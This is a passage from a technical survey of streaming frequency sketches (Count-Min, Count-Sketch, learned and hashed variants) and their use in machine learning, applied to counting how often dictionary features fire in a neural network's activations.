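$$\varepsilon^{-\min(1,\,1/z)}\,\ln(1/\delta)$$

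For *z* up to 1, this is no better than the general bound. The threshold is 1 rather than 1/2 because Count-Min's error depends on the sum of the tail counts, and the sum of 1/*j*ᶻ stays bounded as items are added only when *z* exceeds 1.

The proof for *z* above 1 separates frequent items from the rest, much as the 2002 proof does. Each row has *w* = 3*k* buckets, so with probability at least 2/3 none of the *k* most frequent items shares a bucket with the item in question. The remaining items hold at most a fraction *k*¹⁻ᶻ of the total and add at most *Sk*¹⁻ᶻ/*w* to the bucket on average. With *k* = (1/ε)^(1/*z*) this average is ε*S*/3, so by Markov's inequality they add more than ε*S* with probability at most 1/3. Each row is therefore accurate with probability at least 1/3. The minimum over *d* rows fails only if every row fails, which has probability at most (2/3)ᵈ.

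For ε = 0.0001 and *z* = 1.5, the formula gives about 1,400 buckets per row instead of 27,000. Each row succeeds less often, so getting the failure chance down to 1% takes 12 rows instead of 5, but the whole table is still about an eighth of the size.

Cormode and Muthukrishnan also prove that no other summary can improve on this order of growth. Their proof uses a known limit on communication. If one person holds a string of bits and sends another a single message that lets the receiver read any bit they choose, the message must be about as long as the string. Cormode and Muthukrishnan encode the string in the counts of a stream, so an accurate summary of those counts could serve as the message. A summary much smaller than their bound would break the limit.

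Many real streams are not skewed enough to benefit. Cormode and Muthukrishnan cite earlier studies that found exponents of 0.65 to 0.8 for web page requests, 0.9 to 1.1 for file transfer sizes, and up to 1.5 for how deep visitors go into a website. For an exponent *z* above 1, Berinde and colleagues prove that Misra-Gries and SpaceSaving achieve the required accuracy with order ε^(−1/*z*) counters and no chance of failure. Skew therefore doesn't weaken the case for those methods when there is only one stream to count.

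### Most items do better than the worst case

The bounds so far limit the error of the unluckiest item. Minton and Price (2012), in *Improved Concentration Bounds for Count-Sketch*, show that most items have much smaller errors. Their theorem covers a table of *R* rows with *k* buckets each, where *k* is at least 2 and the hash functions are fully random. In this theorem *t* is not the number of rows but any positive number up to *R*. For every item *i*,

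$$\Pr\!\left[(\hat{c}_i-c_i)^2 > \frac{t}{R}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j>k}c_j^2}{k}\right] < 2e^{-\Omega(t)}$$

where Ω(*t*) means at least some fixed positive multiple of *t*. Setting *t* = *R* gives the earlier kind of guarantee, in which an error above the tail norm divided by √*k* has a probability that falls exponentially with the number of rows. A small, fixed *t* gives the new result, that the typical squared error is about *R* times smaller than this limit. With 25 rows, the typical error is about a fifth of the worst-case error, up to a constant. Averaging the rows would reduce ordinary noise by the same factor of √*R*, but without the median's resistance to collisions with very frequent items.

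The proof splits a row's error into the part from the *k* most frequent items and the part from all the others. The frequent items contribute nothing with probability at least (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ, which is at least 1/4. The others contribute an error with a standard deviation σ no larger than the tail norm divided by √*k*. Chebyshev's inequality, which the 2002 proof uses, shows only that this error rarely exceeds a few σ. Minton and Price need to show that it is often much smaller than σ, and they prove that for any η up to 1, it is below ησ with probability at least a constant times η.

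Random signs alone don't always allow a sum near zero. For example, three items with counts of 100 can only add up to ±100 or ±300. In a Count-Sketch row, however, each item also has at least a one-half chance of falling into a different bucket and contributing nothing, so the sum can be near zero. Minton and Price use this in a proof based on the Fourier transform, which represents a probability distribution as a combination of waves of different frequencies. If a symmetric random quantity is zero at least half the time, its transform is never negative. The probability of a small error is at least an integral over all frequencies, and no part of that integral is negative, so dropping the high frequencies still leaves a lower bound. The inequality cos *x* ≥ 1 − *x*²/2 is enough to bound the low-frequency part.

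The last step bounds the median error. If each row's error is smaller than *x* in absolute value with probability *p*, then by symmetry it exceeds *x* with probability at most (1 − *p*)/2. The median can exceed *x* only if at least half the rows do, and errors below −*x* are handled the same way. By a Chernoff bound, the probability of either event is at most 2*e*^(−*Rp*²/2). Taking η = √(*t*/*R*) makes *p* proportional to √(*t*/*R*), so the exponent is proportional to *t*, as the theorem states.

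Minton and Price prove that no linear sketch of the same size can do better for all data, apart from the constant in the exponent, as long as *t* is at most log(*m*/*k*). They also show that the squared error of the whole top-*k* list is smaller than the earlier bound by a factor proportional to the number of rows, if that number is at least proportional to log *m* and the Zipf exponent is above 1/2.

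Minton and Price simulated a million items drawn from a Pareto distribution with parameter 1.25 (a Zipf exponent of 0.8). For *R* rows of *C* buckets, the theorem predicts a typical error proportional to 1/(*R*⁰·⁵*C*⁰·⁸). When they divided the measured errors by this quantity, the distributions for many different table sizes nearly coincided and looked like a bell curve. Count-Min had larger errors. Minton and Price put the constants in their bounds between 1/2 and 2, although the error of top-*k* lists levelled off at about three times the predicted scale. For the top 25 of 10,000 items, 26 rows of 100 buckets were enough to reach that level. The 2002 proof guarantees only 8γ, so relying on its constants would lead a designer to build a much larger table than typical items require.

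The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes fully random hash functions, which a program can implement only by storing a separate random choice for every item. With 2²⁰ features and five rows of 4,096 buckets, these choices take 13 bits per feature in each row. The total is about 8.5 megabytes, roughly a hundred times the size of the sketch and twice the size of an exact array of four-byte counters. Minton and Price point out that an operator who keeps thousands of tables can share one set of functions among them, and tables that are to be subtracted must share functions anyway. For pairs of features, storing the choices is infeasible. Minton and Price suggest a pseudorandom generator that increases the space by a logarithmic factor. They also expect simpler functions to work when the data are varied enough, but can cite a proof only for special cases.

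The guarantees for randomised sketches also assume that whoever produces the data hasn't seen the hash functions or earlier answers. If they have, the guarantees can fail.

### How many rows to use

A designer can arrange a fixed number of buckets in a few long rows or many short ones. In the formula that Minton and Price tested, doubling the number of rows divides the typical error by 1.41, while doubling the length of each row divides it by 1.74. At that exponent, long rows therefore reduce the error more for the same memory, provided there are enough rows for the median to work.

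Aamand, Indyk and Vakilian (2019), in *(Learned) Frequency Estimation Algorithms under Zipfian Distribution*, prove a version of this for *z* = 1. They measure a query's expected error when the chance of querying an item is proportional to its count. If the top item's count is scaled to 1, a Count-Sketch with *B* buckets in total and an odd number *R* ≥ 3 of rows has an expected error of at most order √*R*/*B* and at least order √*R*/(*B* log *R*). A single row has an error of order (log *B*)/*B*, because one collision with a frequent item is enough to make the estimate badly wrong. With three rows, the median is badly wrong only if at least two rows are badly wrong in the same direction. Three rows are therefore as good as any other number, up to a constant factor, although designers often use a number proportional to log *m*.

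Their result concerns average error, but rare large errors matter when a monitor searches a whole dictionary for the most frequent features. In the running example of 2²⁰ features, each feature has about a 1 in 410 chance of sharing a bucket with one of the ten most frequent features in a given row of 4,096 buckets. With three rows, about nine features would have two such collisions pushing their estimates in the same direction. Roughly half of these would have estimates millions of firings too high and could appear near the top of the list. With five rows, it would take three such collisions, and the expected number of affected features falls to about 0.04. A few extra rows are worth the added memory and computation when the operator looks up every feature.

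### Separate counters for predicted heavy hitters

A few items account for most of a skewed stream, so one improvement is to keep them out of the shared buckets. To do this, Hsu, Indyk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-Based Frequency Estimation Algorithms*, train a neural network on past data to recognise items that are likely to be heavy hitters, meaning items with very large counts. Each item the network classifies as heavy gets its own exact counter, and all other items go into an ordinary Count-Min or Count-Sketch table.

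The network has to classify an item by its content, such as the text of a search query, because a new item has no history. According to the project page *Frequency Estimation in Streaming Data?* (Hsu, Indyk and colleagues, 2019), the network learned to group internet connections with similar destination addresses, which let it classify connections that were not in its training data. The combined method had a lower overall error than the standard sketches on traffic and search logs.

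Aamand and colleagues calculate how much this can help at *z* = 1, assuming that the predictor makes no mistakes and that the exact counters and the sketch each take a fixed share of the *B* buckets. The orders of growth below are for a small constant number of rows in the standard sketches and a single row in the learned ones.

| Table | Standard sketch | With perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|
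| Count-Min | log(*m*/*B*)/*B* | log²(*m*/*B*)/(*B* log *m*) |
| Count-Sketch | 1/*B* | log(*m*/*B*)/(*B* log *m*) |

In both cases the improvement is a factor of log *m*/log(*m*/*B*). Ignoring constants, this is 2.5 for 2²⁰ items and 2¹² buckets, and 5 for the same number of items and 2¹⁶ buckets. The gain for Count-Sketch comes almost entirely from the frequent items, which have no error because they are counted separately. Each item that remains in the sketch has an expected error of order 1/*B*, the same as in a standard Count-Sketch with three rows. Separate counters therefore reduce the average error without making many more rare items distinguishable from noise. They also remove most of the large collisions that the median guards against, so one row is enough.

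Aamand and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 synthetic items with *z* = 1 and perfect predictions. With 1,000 buckets, the error was 0.054 for a three-row Count-Sketch, 0.026 for learned Count-Min and 0.0006 for learned Count-Sketch. The last figure appears too small. The Count-Min figure matches a direct calculation from the settings they describe, but a lower bound they prove in the same paper implies an error of at least 0.0023 for learned Count-Sketch on the same scale. Learned Count-Sketch would then improve on the standard version by a factor of at most about 23, rather than the 94 implied by the published numbers.

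Aamand and colleagues show that the error of learned Count-Sketch keeps the same order as with perfect predictions if the predictor misclassifies each item with probability at most of order 1/log *B*, where *B* is the number of buckets. For 4,096 buckets, 1/ln *B* is about 0.12, so the predictor can be moderately inaccurate. Du, Wang and Mitzenmacher (2021), in *Putting the "Learning" into Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Frequency Estimation*, argue for training the predictor to suit the sketch.

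A monitor for dictionary features doesn't need a neural network to identify the frequent ones. Because the feature numbers are fixed, the operator can count every feature exactly on a sample of text and give the most frequent ones their own counters. Mistakes do little harm. A feature that turns out to be rare wastes a counter, and a common feature that the operator overlooked goes into the sketch, as it would have anyway. The list of frequent features would go out of date if the traffic changed, and a previously rare feature that became more common could again add noise to the shared buckets.

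### Setting small estimates to zero

In *Improved Frequency Estimation Algorithms with and without Predictions* (2023), Aamand, Chen and colleagues reduce the average error by having the program report zero when an estimate it reads from a Count-Sketch is no larger than the expected noise.

If an item's true count is far below the noise, reporting zero gives an error equal to that small count, whereas the original estimate would be off by about as much as the noise. If the true count is similar to the noise, the two errors are about the same size. The full algorithm uses several small Count-Sketch tables, whose number grows as log log *m*, to decide whether an item's count is above the threshold. If it is, the algorithm takes the estimate from a larger table. For *z* = 1, the expected error is of order (log *B* + *P*)/(*B* log *m*), where *P* is a power of log log *m*. Perfect predictions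 of the heavy hitters lower it to order 1/(*B* log *m*), a factor of log *m* below the standard Count-Sketch.

This threshold is tuned for counts that follow a Zipf distribution. Aamand, Chen and colleagues also describe a variant that estimates the noise from the stream itself. Its expected error is no worse than that of an ordinary Count-Sketch with slightly fewer buckets, whatever the distribution of counts.

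The experiments used a simplified version of the algorithm with a single three-row table. They ran it on internet traffic, where a typical minute contained 30 million packets from one million addresses, and on search logs with about 300,000 queries a day. With 300 counters in total, the error was up to 4 times smaller than with the standard Count-Sketch. With predictions, it was up to 17 times smaller than with the method of Hsu and colleagues. Just setting negative estimates to zero improved the older methods considerably, but their errors were still larger. The advantage shrank as the tables grew. Predictions generally did not help on the traffic data, where the predictor was poor, but they helped on the search data, where it was more accurate.

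These comparisons weight each item's error by its count, which suits a search engine whose users mostly ask about common items. In the running example, the rarer half of the dictionary would get only about 5% of the weight. A method can therefore score well while reporting zero for nearly all rare features, and Aamand, Chen and colleagues designed their method to report zero for counts below the noise. For a safety monitor, a reported zero would mean only that the sketch could not distinguish the count from zero. The feature might still have fired thousands of times. In a table of differences between two periods, negative estimates can represent real decreases, so an operator should set an estimate to zero only when its absolute value is small.

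### Learned summaries since 2024

Recent work mostly addresses the practical weaknesses of predictors. *Learning-based Sketches for Frequency Estimation in Data Streams without Ground Truth* (2024) argues that predictors trained offline on labelled data are hard to use in real applications. It applies learning when recovering the counts from the sketch, so no predictor has to examine each arriving item. The need for labelled data is less of a problem for dictionary features, since exact counts on a sample of text are easy to obtain.

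Monitoring often focuses on recent activity, such as the last hour of traffic. *Learning-Augmented Frequency Estimation in Sliding Windows* (2024) notes that earlier learned methods perform poorly when counting only recent items, and it uses a model to filter out items that are likely to be rare.

Others have added predictions to the counter-based summaries. *Learning-Based Heavy Hitters and Flow Frequency Estimation in Streams* (2024) uses them to influence which items SpaceSaving keeps on its list. *Learning-Augmented Frequent Directions* (2025) proves that Misra-Gries with predictions matches the best known error bounds for learned frequency estimation. Those bounds are for Zipf counts, but the algorithm is deterministic and not tailored to that distribution. In experiments, it was at least as accurate as the competing methods.

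## Hashed summaries enter machine learning, 2009–2025

A Count-Sketch bucket can sum any numbers, not only counts. From 2009 onwards, machine-learning researchers used hashed tables to store a classifier's inputs, its learned weights, and the records that a training algorithm keeps for each weight. These systems show how much harm shared buckets do in practice.

### Feature hashing

A spam filter can represent an email as a long vector with one position for each word in the vocabulary, and learn a weight for each position. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, shortened this vector by hashing the words into *b* buckets with random signs. "Feature" here means an input to the classifier, such as a word. This is a Count-Sketch with one row and no median, because the filter doesn't need to recover individual words. It takes the buckets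 as input and learns one weight for each.

The filter computes its score as an inner product, multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. With random signs, the inner product of two hashed vectors is correct on average, and its typical error is of order 1/√*b* for vectors of length 1. An earlier version of the method had no signs, which made its inner products systematically wrong.

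Weinberger and colleagues tested the method on 3.2 million emails from 433,167 users, containing 40 million different words. They set the filter to block 1% of legitimate mail and measured how much spam got through. They treated a table of 2²⁶ buckets as equivalent to no hashing, although about 45% of the words would share a bucket at that size. Accuracy had stopped improving by 2²² buckets, or nearly ten words per bucket, so collisions probably mattered little at either size.

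They then gave each user a personal filter by hashing every word a second time together with the user's identity. This created 16 trillion possible inputs for only 2²² buckets, yet the personal filters let through 30% less spam than the shared one. One likely reason the collisions did little harm is that an email contains only a tiny fraction of all possible words, so few of its own words collide with each other. Training can also fit each bucket's weight to whichever of its words matter most.

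### When hashing preserves lengths

Methods such as nearest-neighbour search depend on the distance between vectors, which is the length of their difference. Write φ(**x**) for the hashed version of a vector **x**, and let *I*ᵢⱼ again be 1 if entries *i* and *j* share a bucket and 0 if they don't. Then

$$\lVert\phi(\mathbf{x})\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} I_{ij}\,s(i)\,s(j)\,x_i x_j$$

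The error comes only from pairs that collide, and it is proportional to the product of their values. A collision between two large entries can therefore ruin the result. The vector (1, 1, 0, …, 0), whose squared length is 2, is a simple case:

- If the two 1s fall into different buckets, the hashed squared length is 1² + 1² = 2.
- If they share a bucket, it is (1 + 1)² = 4 or (1 − 1)² = 0.

When a vector has only two nonzero entries, the chance that they hash to the same one of *b* buckets is only 1/*b*, but no other entries dilute the error if they do. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021) gives vectors with a few 1s and zeros elsewhere as the hard cases for feature hashing.

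Suppose a designer has 50,000 buckets and wants the error in the squared length to stay below 10%, with a failure chance of at most 0.2%. A vector with 20 equal non-zero entries doesn't meet this standard, because one collision changes its squared length by 10% and the chance that some pair collides is about 0.38%. A vector with 10,000 equal entries has about 1,000 colliding pairs, but each changes the squared length by only 0.02%, and the random signs make most of the changes cancel, so the typical error is about 0.6%.

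The general condition limits the ratio of a vector's largest entry to its length. This ratio is 0.22 for the vector with 20 equal entries and 0.01 for the one with 10,000. Weinberger and colleagues proved that hashing preserves lengths when the ratio is small enough, but in this example their theorem requires a ratio below about 0.0005. A vector needs at least about 4 million non-zero entries to have a ratio that low.

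Freksen, Kamma and Larsen (2018), in *Fully Understanding the Hashing Trick*, found how the true limit depends on the number of buckets *b*, the tolerance ε and the failure chance δ. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\min\left\{\frac{\lg\!\big(\varepsilon b/\lg\frac{1}{\delta}\big)}{\lg\frac{1}{\delta}},\;\sqrt{\frac{\lg\!\big(\varepsilon^2 b/\lg\frac{1}{\delta}\big)}{\lg\frac{1}{\delta}}}\right\}$$

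where lg is the logarithm to base 2. Their proof gives a constant of only 1/64. In their experiments, a constant of 0.725 was safe except for vectors with seven or fewer non-zero entries. With that constant, the limit in the example is about 0.18, so about 30 equal entries are enough.

The formula applies when *b* is between two thresholds. If *b* is below a constant times lg(1/δ)/ε², the error guarantee fails for some vectors, however evenly their length is spread over their entries. If *b* is at least 2/(ε²δ), the guarantee holds for every vector by Chebyshev's inequality, because the squared length of a hashed unit vector has a variance of at most 2/*b*. In the example, this upper threshold is 100,000 buckets, twice as many as the designer has.

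Dividing each input among several buckets relaxes the condition. Jagadeesan (2019), in *Understanding Sparse JL for Feature Hashing*, proved that the permitted ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of buckets per input. On real data sets, using 8 or 16 buckets per input instead of one reduced the failure rate by up to a factor of ten, though each input then needs 8 or 16 additions.

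A Count-Sketch table also places each input in several buckets. To estimate only a vector's length, an operator can compute the length of each row and take the median. Each row then needs to be accurate only somewhat more than half the time, and a number of buckets proportional to 1/ε² ensures this for any vector, however large its largest entry. But Freksen and colleagues point out that this median is not the length of any single hashed vector, which rules it out for some uses, including nearest-neighbour search.

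A feature monitor can use the length of the difference between two tables to measure how much the counts changed overall, without looking up any feature. Taking the median across rows keeps this measurement reliable even if a few features account for most of the change. A one-row table that feeds a classifier lacks this protection, and whether it meets the largest-entry condition depends on how often the most common dictionary features fire.

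### Recovering the weights of a classifier

After feature hashing, each weight belongs to a bucket, so the weights don't show which words the filter relies on. *Sketching Linear Classifiers over Data Streams* (Tai, Sharan and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with the Weight-Median Sketch, which stores a classifier's weights in a Count-Sketch table.

1. To classify an example, the program hashes its inputs with the bucket and sign functions of every row and takes the inner product with the table.
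2. It compares the prediction with the correct label and works out how far to adjust the weights.
3. It adds the adjustment for each input to the table in the same way as it would add a count.
4. To estimate the weight of a particular input, it reads the table as it would for a count.

In this method, each update depends on a prediction made from the table, so collision errors affect later updates, unlike in counting, where the amount added doesn't depend on the table's contents. Tai and colleagues proved that the estimates still stay close to the weights of an uncompressed classifier. Their guarantee is weaker than the one for counts because the table size grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², and for a single pass over the data it holds only if the examples arrive in random order.

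A variant called the Active-Set Weight-Median Sketch worked better. It stores the largest weights exactly in a separate list and puts only the rest in the table. The most accurate configuration used half its memory for the list and half for a single row of buckets. The list resembles the separate counters for predicted heavy hitters, but the program chooses the entries as it learns instead of using a predictor.

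Tai and colleagues allowed each method between 2 and 32 kilobytes of memory. The full weights took up 0.4 megabytes for a set of news articles, 25.8 for a set of web addresses and 161.8 for an algebra data set from a data-mining competition. On the news articles, the active-set version recovered the largest weights with a quarter of the error produced by a SpaceSaving list of the most frequent inputs. Its classification error was 0.5–3.7% lower than feature hashing's on the news articles and at most 0.5% lower on the other two sets. Tai and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer collisions with large weights, which more than made up for the smaller hash table.

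They show the loss of classification accuracy against an uncompressed classifier only in a chart, but they report numbers for the quality of the weights in another experiment. They trained classifiers to recognise the largest fifth of payments in records of US election campaign spending, then compared each attribute's weight with its relative risk, meaning how much more often a payment was large when the attribute was present. The correlation was 0.95 for the uncompressed classifier, which used 4.2 megabytes for its weights, and 0.91 for the sketch, which used 32 kilobytes.

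Two other experiments resemble feature monitoring. In the first, Tai and colleagues looked for internet addresses that were much more common in one traffic stream than in another. They trained the classifier to tell the two streams apart, so the addresses with the largest relative difference received the largest weights. The sketch found over four times as many of these addresses as a pair of Count-Min tables with the same total memory, and still did better when the tables had eight times as much. Charikar and colleagues had left open the problem of finding the items with the largest percentage change, and this method is a practical way to look for them.

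The method would give a large weight to a feature that went from 100 firings to 10,000, provided there were enough examples to learn from. But Tai and colleagues compared streams that ran at the same time. If a monitor processed all of last week's text and then all of this week's, the classifier would see every example of one class before any of the other. Tai and colleagues say a single pass is unlikely to work with examples in that order. The operator would have to keep a sample of last week's activations and mix it with the new ones.

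The second experiment looked for pairs of words that occur together more often than chance would predict. The program trained a classifier to distinguish real pairs from pairs that it made by drawing two words independently. The classifier's weight for a pair approaches the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's actual frequency and the frequency expected by chance. A newswire text of 77.7 million words and punctuation marks contained 47 million distinct pairs. Exact counts would take 188 megabytes, while the sketch used at most 1.4 megabytes. Its estimate for "los angeles" was 7.05, against a true value of 7.20. For "prime minister" it was 7.61 against 6.34, and because these values are logarithms, that error overstates the ratio by a factor of about 3.6. A monitor could use the same approach to find features that have started to fire together.

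### Storing the state of an optimiser

Optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, often store extra numbers for every weight. One optimiser, Adam, stores two running averages for each weight. The first is of the weight's gradient and gives the direction and size of recent corrections, and the second is of the squared gradient. In a language model with a large vocabulary, much of the memory for these averages is used for the input and output layers, which have a row of weights for each word.

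*Compressing Gradient Optimizers via Count-Sketches* describes a table that hashes words to buckets, each holding a row of numbers instead of a single counter. Averages of gradients go into a Count-Sketch, which can handle negative values, and averages of squared gradients, which are never negative, go into a Count-Min table. Each training step updates only the buckets for words in the current batch of text.

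The main test was to train a language model with a vocabulary of 793,471 words, using tables a fifth of the original size with about 15 words per bucket. The table below gives total memory during training and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

| What the sketches store | Memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11,707 MB | 39.90 |
| Averages of squared gradients | 10,167 MB | 39.88 |
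| Both averages | 8,591 MB | 40.55 |

Sketching both averages saved 27% of the memory with a small loss of accuracy. A smaller experiment used much heavier compression, hashing 33,278 words into three rows of 16 buckets, or about 2,080 words per bucket. Sketching raised perplexity from 94.25 to 95.93 with an optimiser that keeps only gradient averages, and from 105.14 to 109.24 with Adam when both averages were sketched.

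With 2,080 words sharing each bucket, the estimate for an uncommon word must consist almost entirely of other words' gradients. Training still worked, which shows that it tolerates poor estimates, not that the individual values were accurate. A monitor that reports how often a feature fired can't rely on the same tolerance.

The optimiser's stored values were heavy-tailed, and on average less than a fifth of the entries made up half the total. The set of the 100 largest entries changed during training, so a fixed list with an exact counter for each would have gone out of date.

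Overestimates in the Count-Min table also made the optimiser's steps too small, because it takes smaller steps for weights with large squared gradients. The remedy was to multiply the whole table by a constant below 1 at regular intervals. In a face-recognition test with an optimiser called Adagrad, halving the table every 125 steps raised accuracy from 68.37% to 69.28%. This operation shrinks every past count by the same factor, so a feature monitor could use it to give recent traffic more weight.

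After building a table, an operator can also halve its size by adding one half of each row to the other. For a Count-Sketch, this increases the error scale γ by a factor of at least √2. A monitor that stores one table per hour could keep recent tables at full size and shrink the older ones.

### Computing directly on a sketch

In these systems, the program either feeds the buckets to a linear classifier or reads single values from them. Daniely, Lazic and colleagues proved in *Sketching and Neural Networks* (2016) that a small neural network can itself recover individual inputs from a sketch and combine them. Their inputs are long vectors of zeros and ones with at most *k* ones, such as a list of which features are active on one token.

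The sketch has *t* rows of *ek* buckets (*e* ≈ 2.718) and no signs, so it resembles Count-Min. A bucket is 1 if at least one active input falls into it and 0 otherwise. An active input therefore has 1s in all *t* of its buckets. For an inactive input, each bucket has at most a 1/*e* chance of being 1, so the chance that all *t* are 1 is at most *e*⁻ᵗ.

A single unit of the network can check whether an input's *t* buckets are all 1. It adds them up, subtracts *t* − 1 and replaces any negative result with zero, so it outputs 1 if they are and 0 otherwise. To check whether two inputs are active together, a unit does the same with the buckets of both, subtracting one less than the number of buckets. The network needs one such unit for each input or combination it uses, and its final layer takes a weighted sum of their outputs.

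For 50 active features out of 2²⁰, a row needs 136 buckets. Getting all of the roughly one million read-outs right for a given token with 99% probability takes 19 rows, or 2,584 bits in total. Listing the 50 active feature numbers takes only 1,000 bits, so the sketch saves no storage here. Its advantage is a fixed format that a network can compute on directly. Daniely and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but leave open how hard they are to find by training.

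### Sketches of the activations themselves

Some researchers have applied sketching to activations without first splitting them into features. In 2019, a team at Google proposed recursive sketches for networks with separate modules, such as an object detector and a face recogniser. The method multiplies each module's output by a random matrix specific to that module and adds the results into one summary. Reversing the multiplication for one module gives an approximate copy of its output, with noise from the others. The modules must be known in advance, and the method recovers a module's output for a single input rather than counting how often something happened across many inputs.

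Antil and Verma (2025), in *Randomized Matrix Sketching for Neural Network Training and Gradient Monitoring*, sketch the activations of a whole batch of examples. Training normally stores a layer's activation matrix, with one row per example, because the gradient of the next layer's weights is the product of that matrix and the error signals sent back from the output. Antil and Verma instead multiply the activations by random matrices and keep running averages of the results in three small matrices per layer. They reconstruct approximate activations from these averages during the backward pass.

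The quality of the reconstruction depends on a chosen rank *r*, the number of main directions the sketch is meant to capture. Each singular value measures how strongly the matrix extends in one direction. The expected error is at most √6 times the square root of the summed squares of all the singular values except the *r* largest. This square root corresponds to the tail norm in Count-Sketch, with directions in place of items. The bound applies to the running average. Antil and Verma extend it to the current batch by assuming that activation matrices change little from one batch to the next, which is a strong assumption when each batch contains different examples.

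On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks trained with sketched activations reached 93–95% accuracy, compared with 98% for normal training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, both versions reached 80%, but only the final, fully connected layers used sketches. In a third test, with a network that solves a physics equation, the sketches only recorded activations and did not affect training, so all versions had the same error of 0.31. Antil and Verma report that the memory savings in training itself were modest, partly because maintaining the sketches added overhead.

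They consider monitoring the better use. Storing the full gradients of a 16-layer network once per epoch (one pass through the training data) for five epochs would take 320 megabytes, while the sketches take 1.7 megabytes regardless of how long training lasts. This comparison favors the sketches because they keep one running average rather than a separate record for each epoch. An operator who only wants the size of each layer's gradient could instead store a single number per layer.

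To test the monitor, Antil and Verma trained one network normally and another that they had set up to fail. Their sketch-based measure of how many directions the activations cover, which had a maximum of 9 in this setting, was 9.0 for the healthy network and 2.9 for the failing one. Accuracy also clearly distinguished the two, at over 95% against 10–11%, so the test doesn't show that the sketch can detect problems that ordinary measurements miss. They also estimated gradient size from activations alone. If the error signals vanished while the activations stayed large, the estimate would not reflect that the gradient had vanished too.

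A matrix sketch of this kind approximates the activation matrix as a whole, so it has no buckets for individual features, and each of the main directions it preserves may mix many features. A feature that fires on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the matrix, so a low-rank approximation is likely to lose it. Running a dictionary on the reconstructed activations would not recover the lost feature, so to count it, a monitor has to apply the dictionary to the original activations before compressing anything.

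## Activations as compressed records of features, 2022–2026

If superposition occurs in real networks, an activation vector is already a compressed record of features, and the dictionary has to decode it. Decoding errors enter the count vector before the sketch adds its own, so a monitor does not get an error-free list of features even if it applies the dictionary before compressing anything.

### Many features in few dimensions

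Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this kind of compression in networks small enough to inspect completely. Leaving out the fixed offset, they write the weighted sum of feature directions as

$$\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

where **z** lists the feature strengths and the columns **a**ᵢ of the matrix *A* are the directions. When *m* is larger than *d*, many different lists **z** produce the same **x**. Recovering **z** is possible only because nearly all its entries are zero, which rules out most of the alternatives.

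To find out whether training would produce such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial lists **z** in which each strength was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Their model compressed each list to **x** = *A***z** and then estimated the strengths as

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and **b** is a learned bias for each feature. With 20 features and five dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap.

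Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. The features point in opposite directions, so *x* = *z*₁ − *z*₂, and the decoder estimates them as ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). If each feature is either 0 or 1 and fires independently on 1% of tokens, the decoder is wrong only when both fire, which happens once in 10,000 tokens on average. It explains 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains only half, however rare the features are, because it gives a negative estimate for one feature when the other fires.

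When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes this negative interference without adding any error. A negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it lowers the estimates of active features too. Some combinations still can't be decoded. For example, three feature directions 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero when all three features are equally active, so no decoder can tell that case from one in which none is active. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks, whose features nobody knows in advance.

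### How the two compressions differ

A Count-Sketch table is also a matrix times a long list, Φ**c**, where **c** is the vector of feature counts. The matrix Φ has one row for every bucket in the table and one column for every feature. Column *i* contains feature *i*'s sign in each of its buckets and zero everywhere else.

| | Activation vector *A***z** | Count-Sketch table Φ**c** |
|---|---|---|
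| Input | Strengths on one token | Counts over a stream |
| Source of the matrix | Training | Random hash functions |
| Non-zero entries per column | Usually most of them | One for each row of buckets |
| Source of error | Interference | Collisions |

With five rows of 4,096 buckets, a column of Φ has 20,480 entries, of which five are non-zero. A typical column of *A* has few or no zeros. Two random dense directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions have an inner product with a standard deviation of 1/64. In a single row of 4,096 buckets, two columns of Φ have an inner product of ±1 with probability 1/4,096 and zero otherwise, which also gives a standard deviation of 1/64. The standard deviation is the same because nearly every pair of dense directions interferes slightly, while interference in the sketch is limited to the very few pairs that collide, where it is severe.

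The difference matters most when some features are very common. Because compression is linear, the sum of a stream's activation vectors equals *A* times the total strengths, so it already summarizes the stream in *d* numbers. If every firing in the running example has strength 1 and the directions are random, an estimate from this sum has a standard deviation of about one million, the same as an estimate from one Count-Sketch row of 4,096 buckets. But the most frequent feature, with 50 million firings, shifts a typical estimate from the sum by around 780,000. In the Count-Sketch row, it affects only one feature in 4,096, and the typical error is about 34,500. An operator who knew *A* could reduce the problem by estimating the common features first and subtracting them from the sum.

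Training could in principle improve on random directions by controlling which pairs overlap, for example by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely fire together. It could do little to reduce the average overlap. A bound published by Welch in 1974, which Shi and colleagues review, limits how small the overlaps between directions of length 1 can be. For 2²⁰ directions in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0156, which random directions already achieve to three digits.

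This freedom also removes the guarantee that random hashing provides. A network learns *A* from text, so the overlaps in *A* can depend on which features occur together.

### A one-row sketch as a linear autoencoder

A theorem from network measurement makes the resemblance exact in a simple case. Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Locality-Sensitive Sketching for Resilient Network Flow Monitoring*, show that a sketch with one row of buckets is a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it without any ReLU. Inserting items multiplies the count vector by a matrix, and looking them up multiplies the result by the transpose of that matrix:

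$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = \Phi^{\top}\Phi\,\mathbf{c}$$

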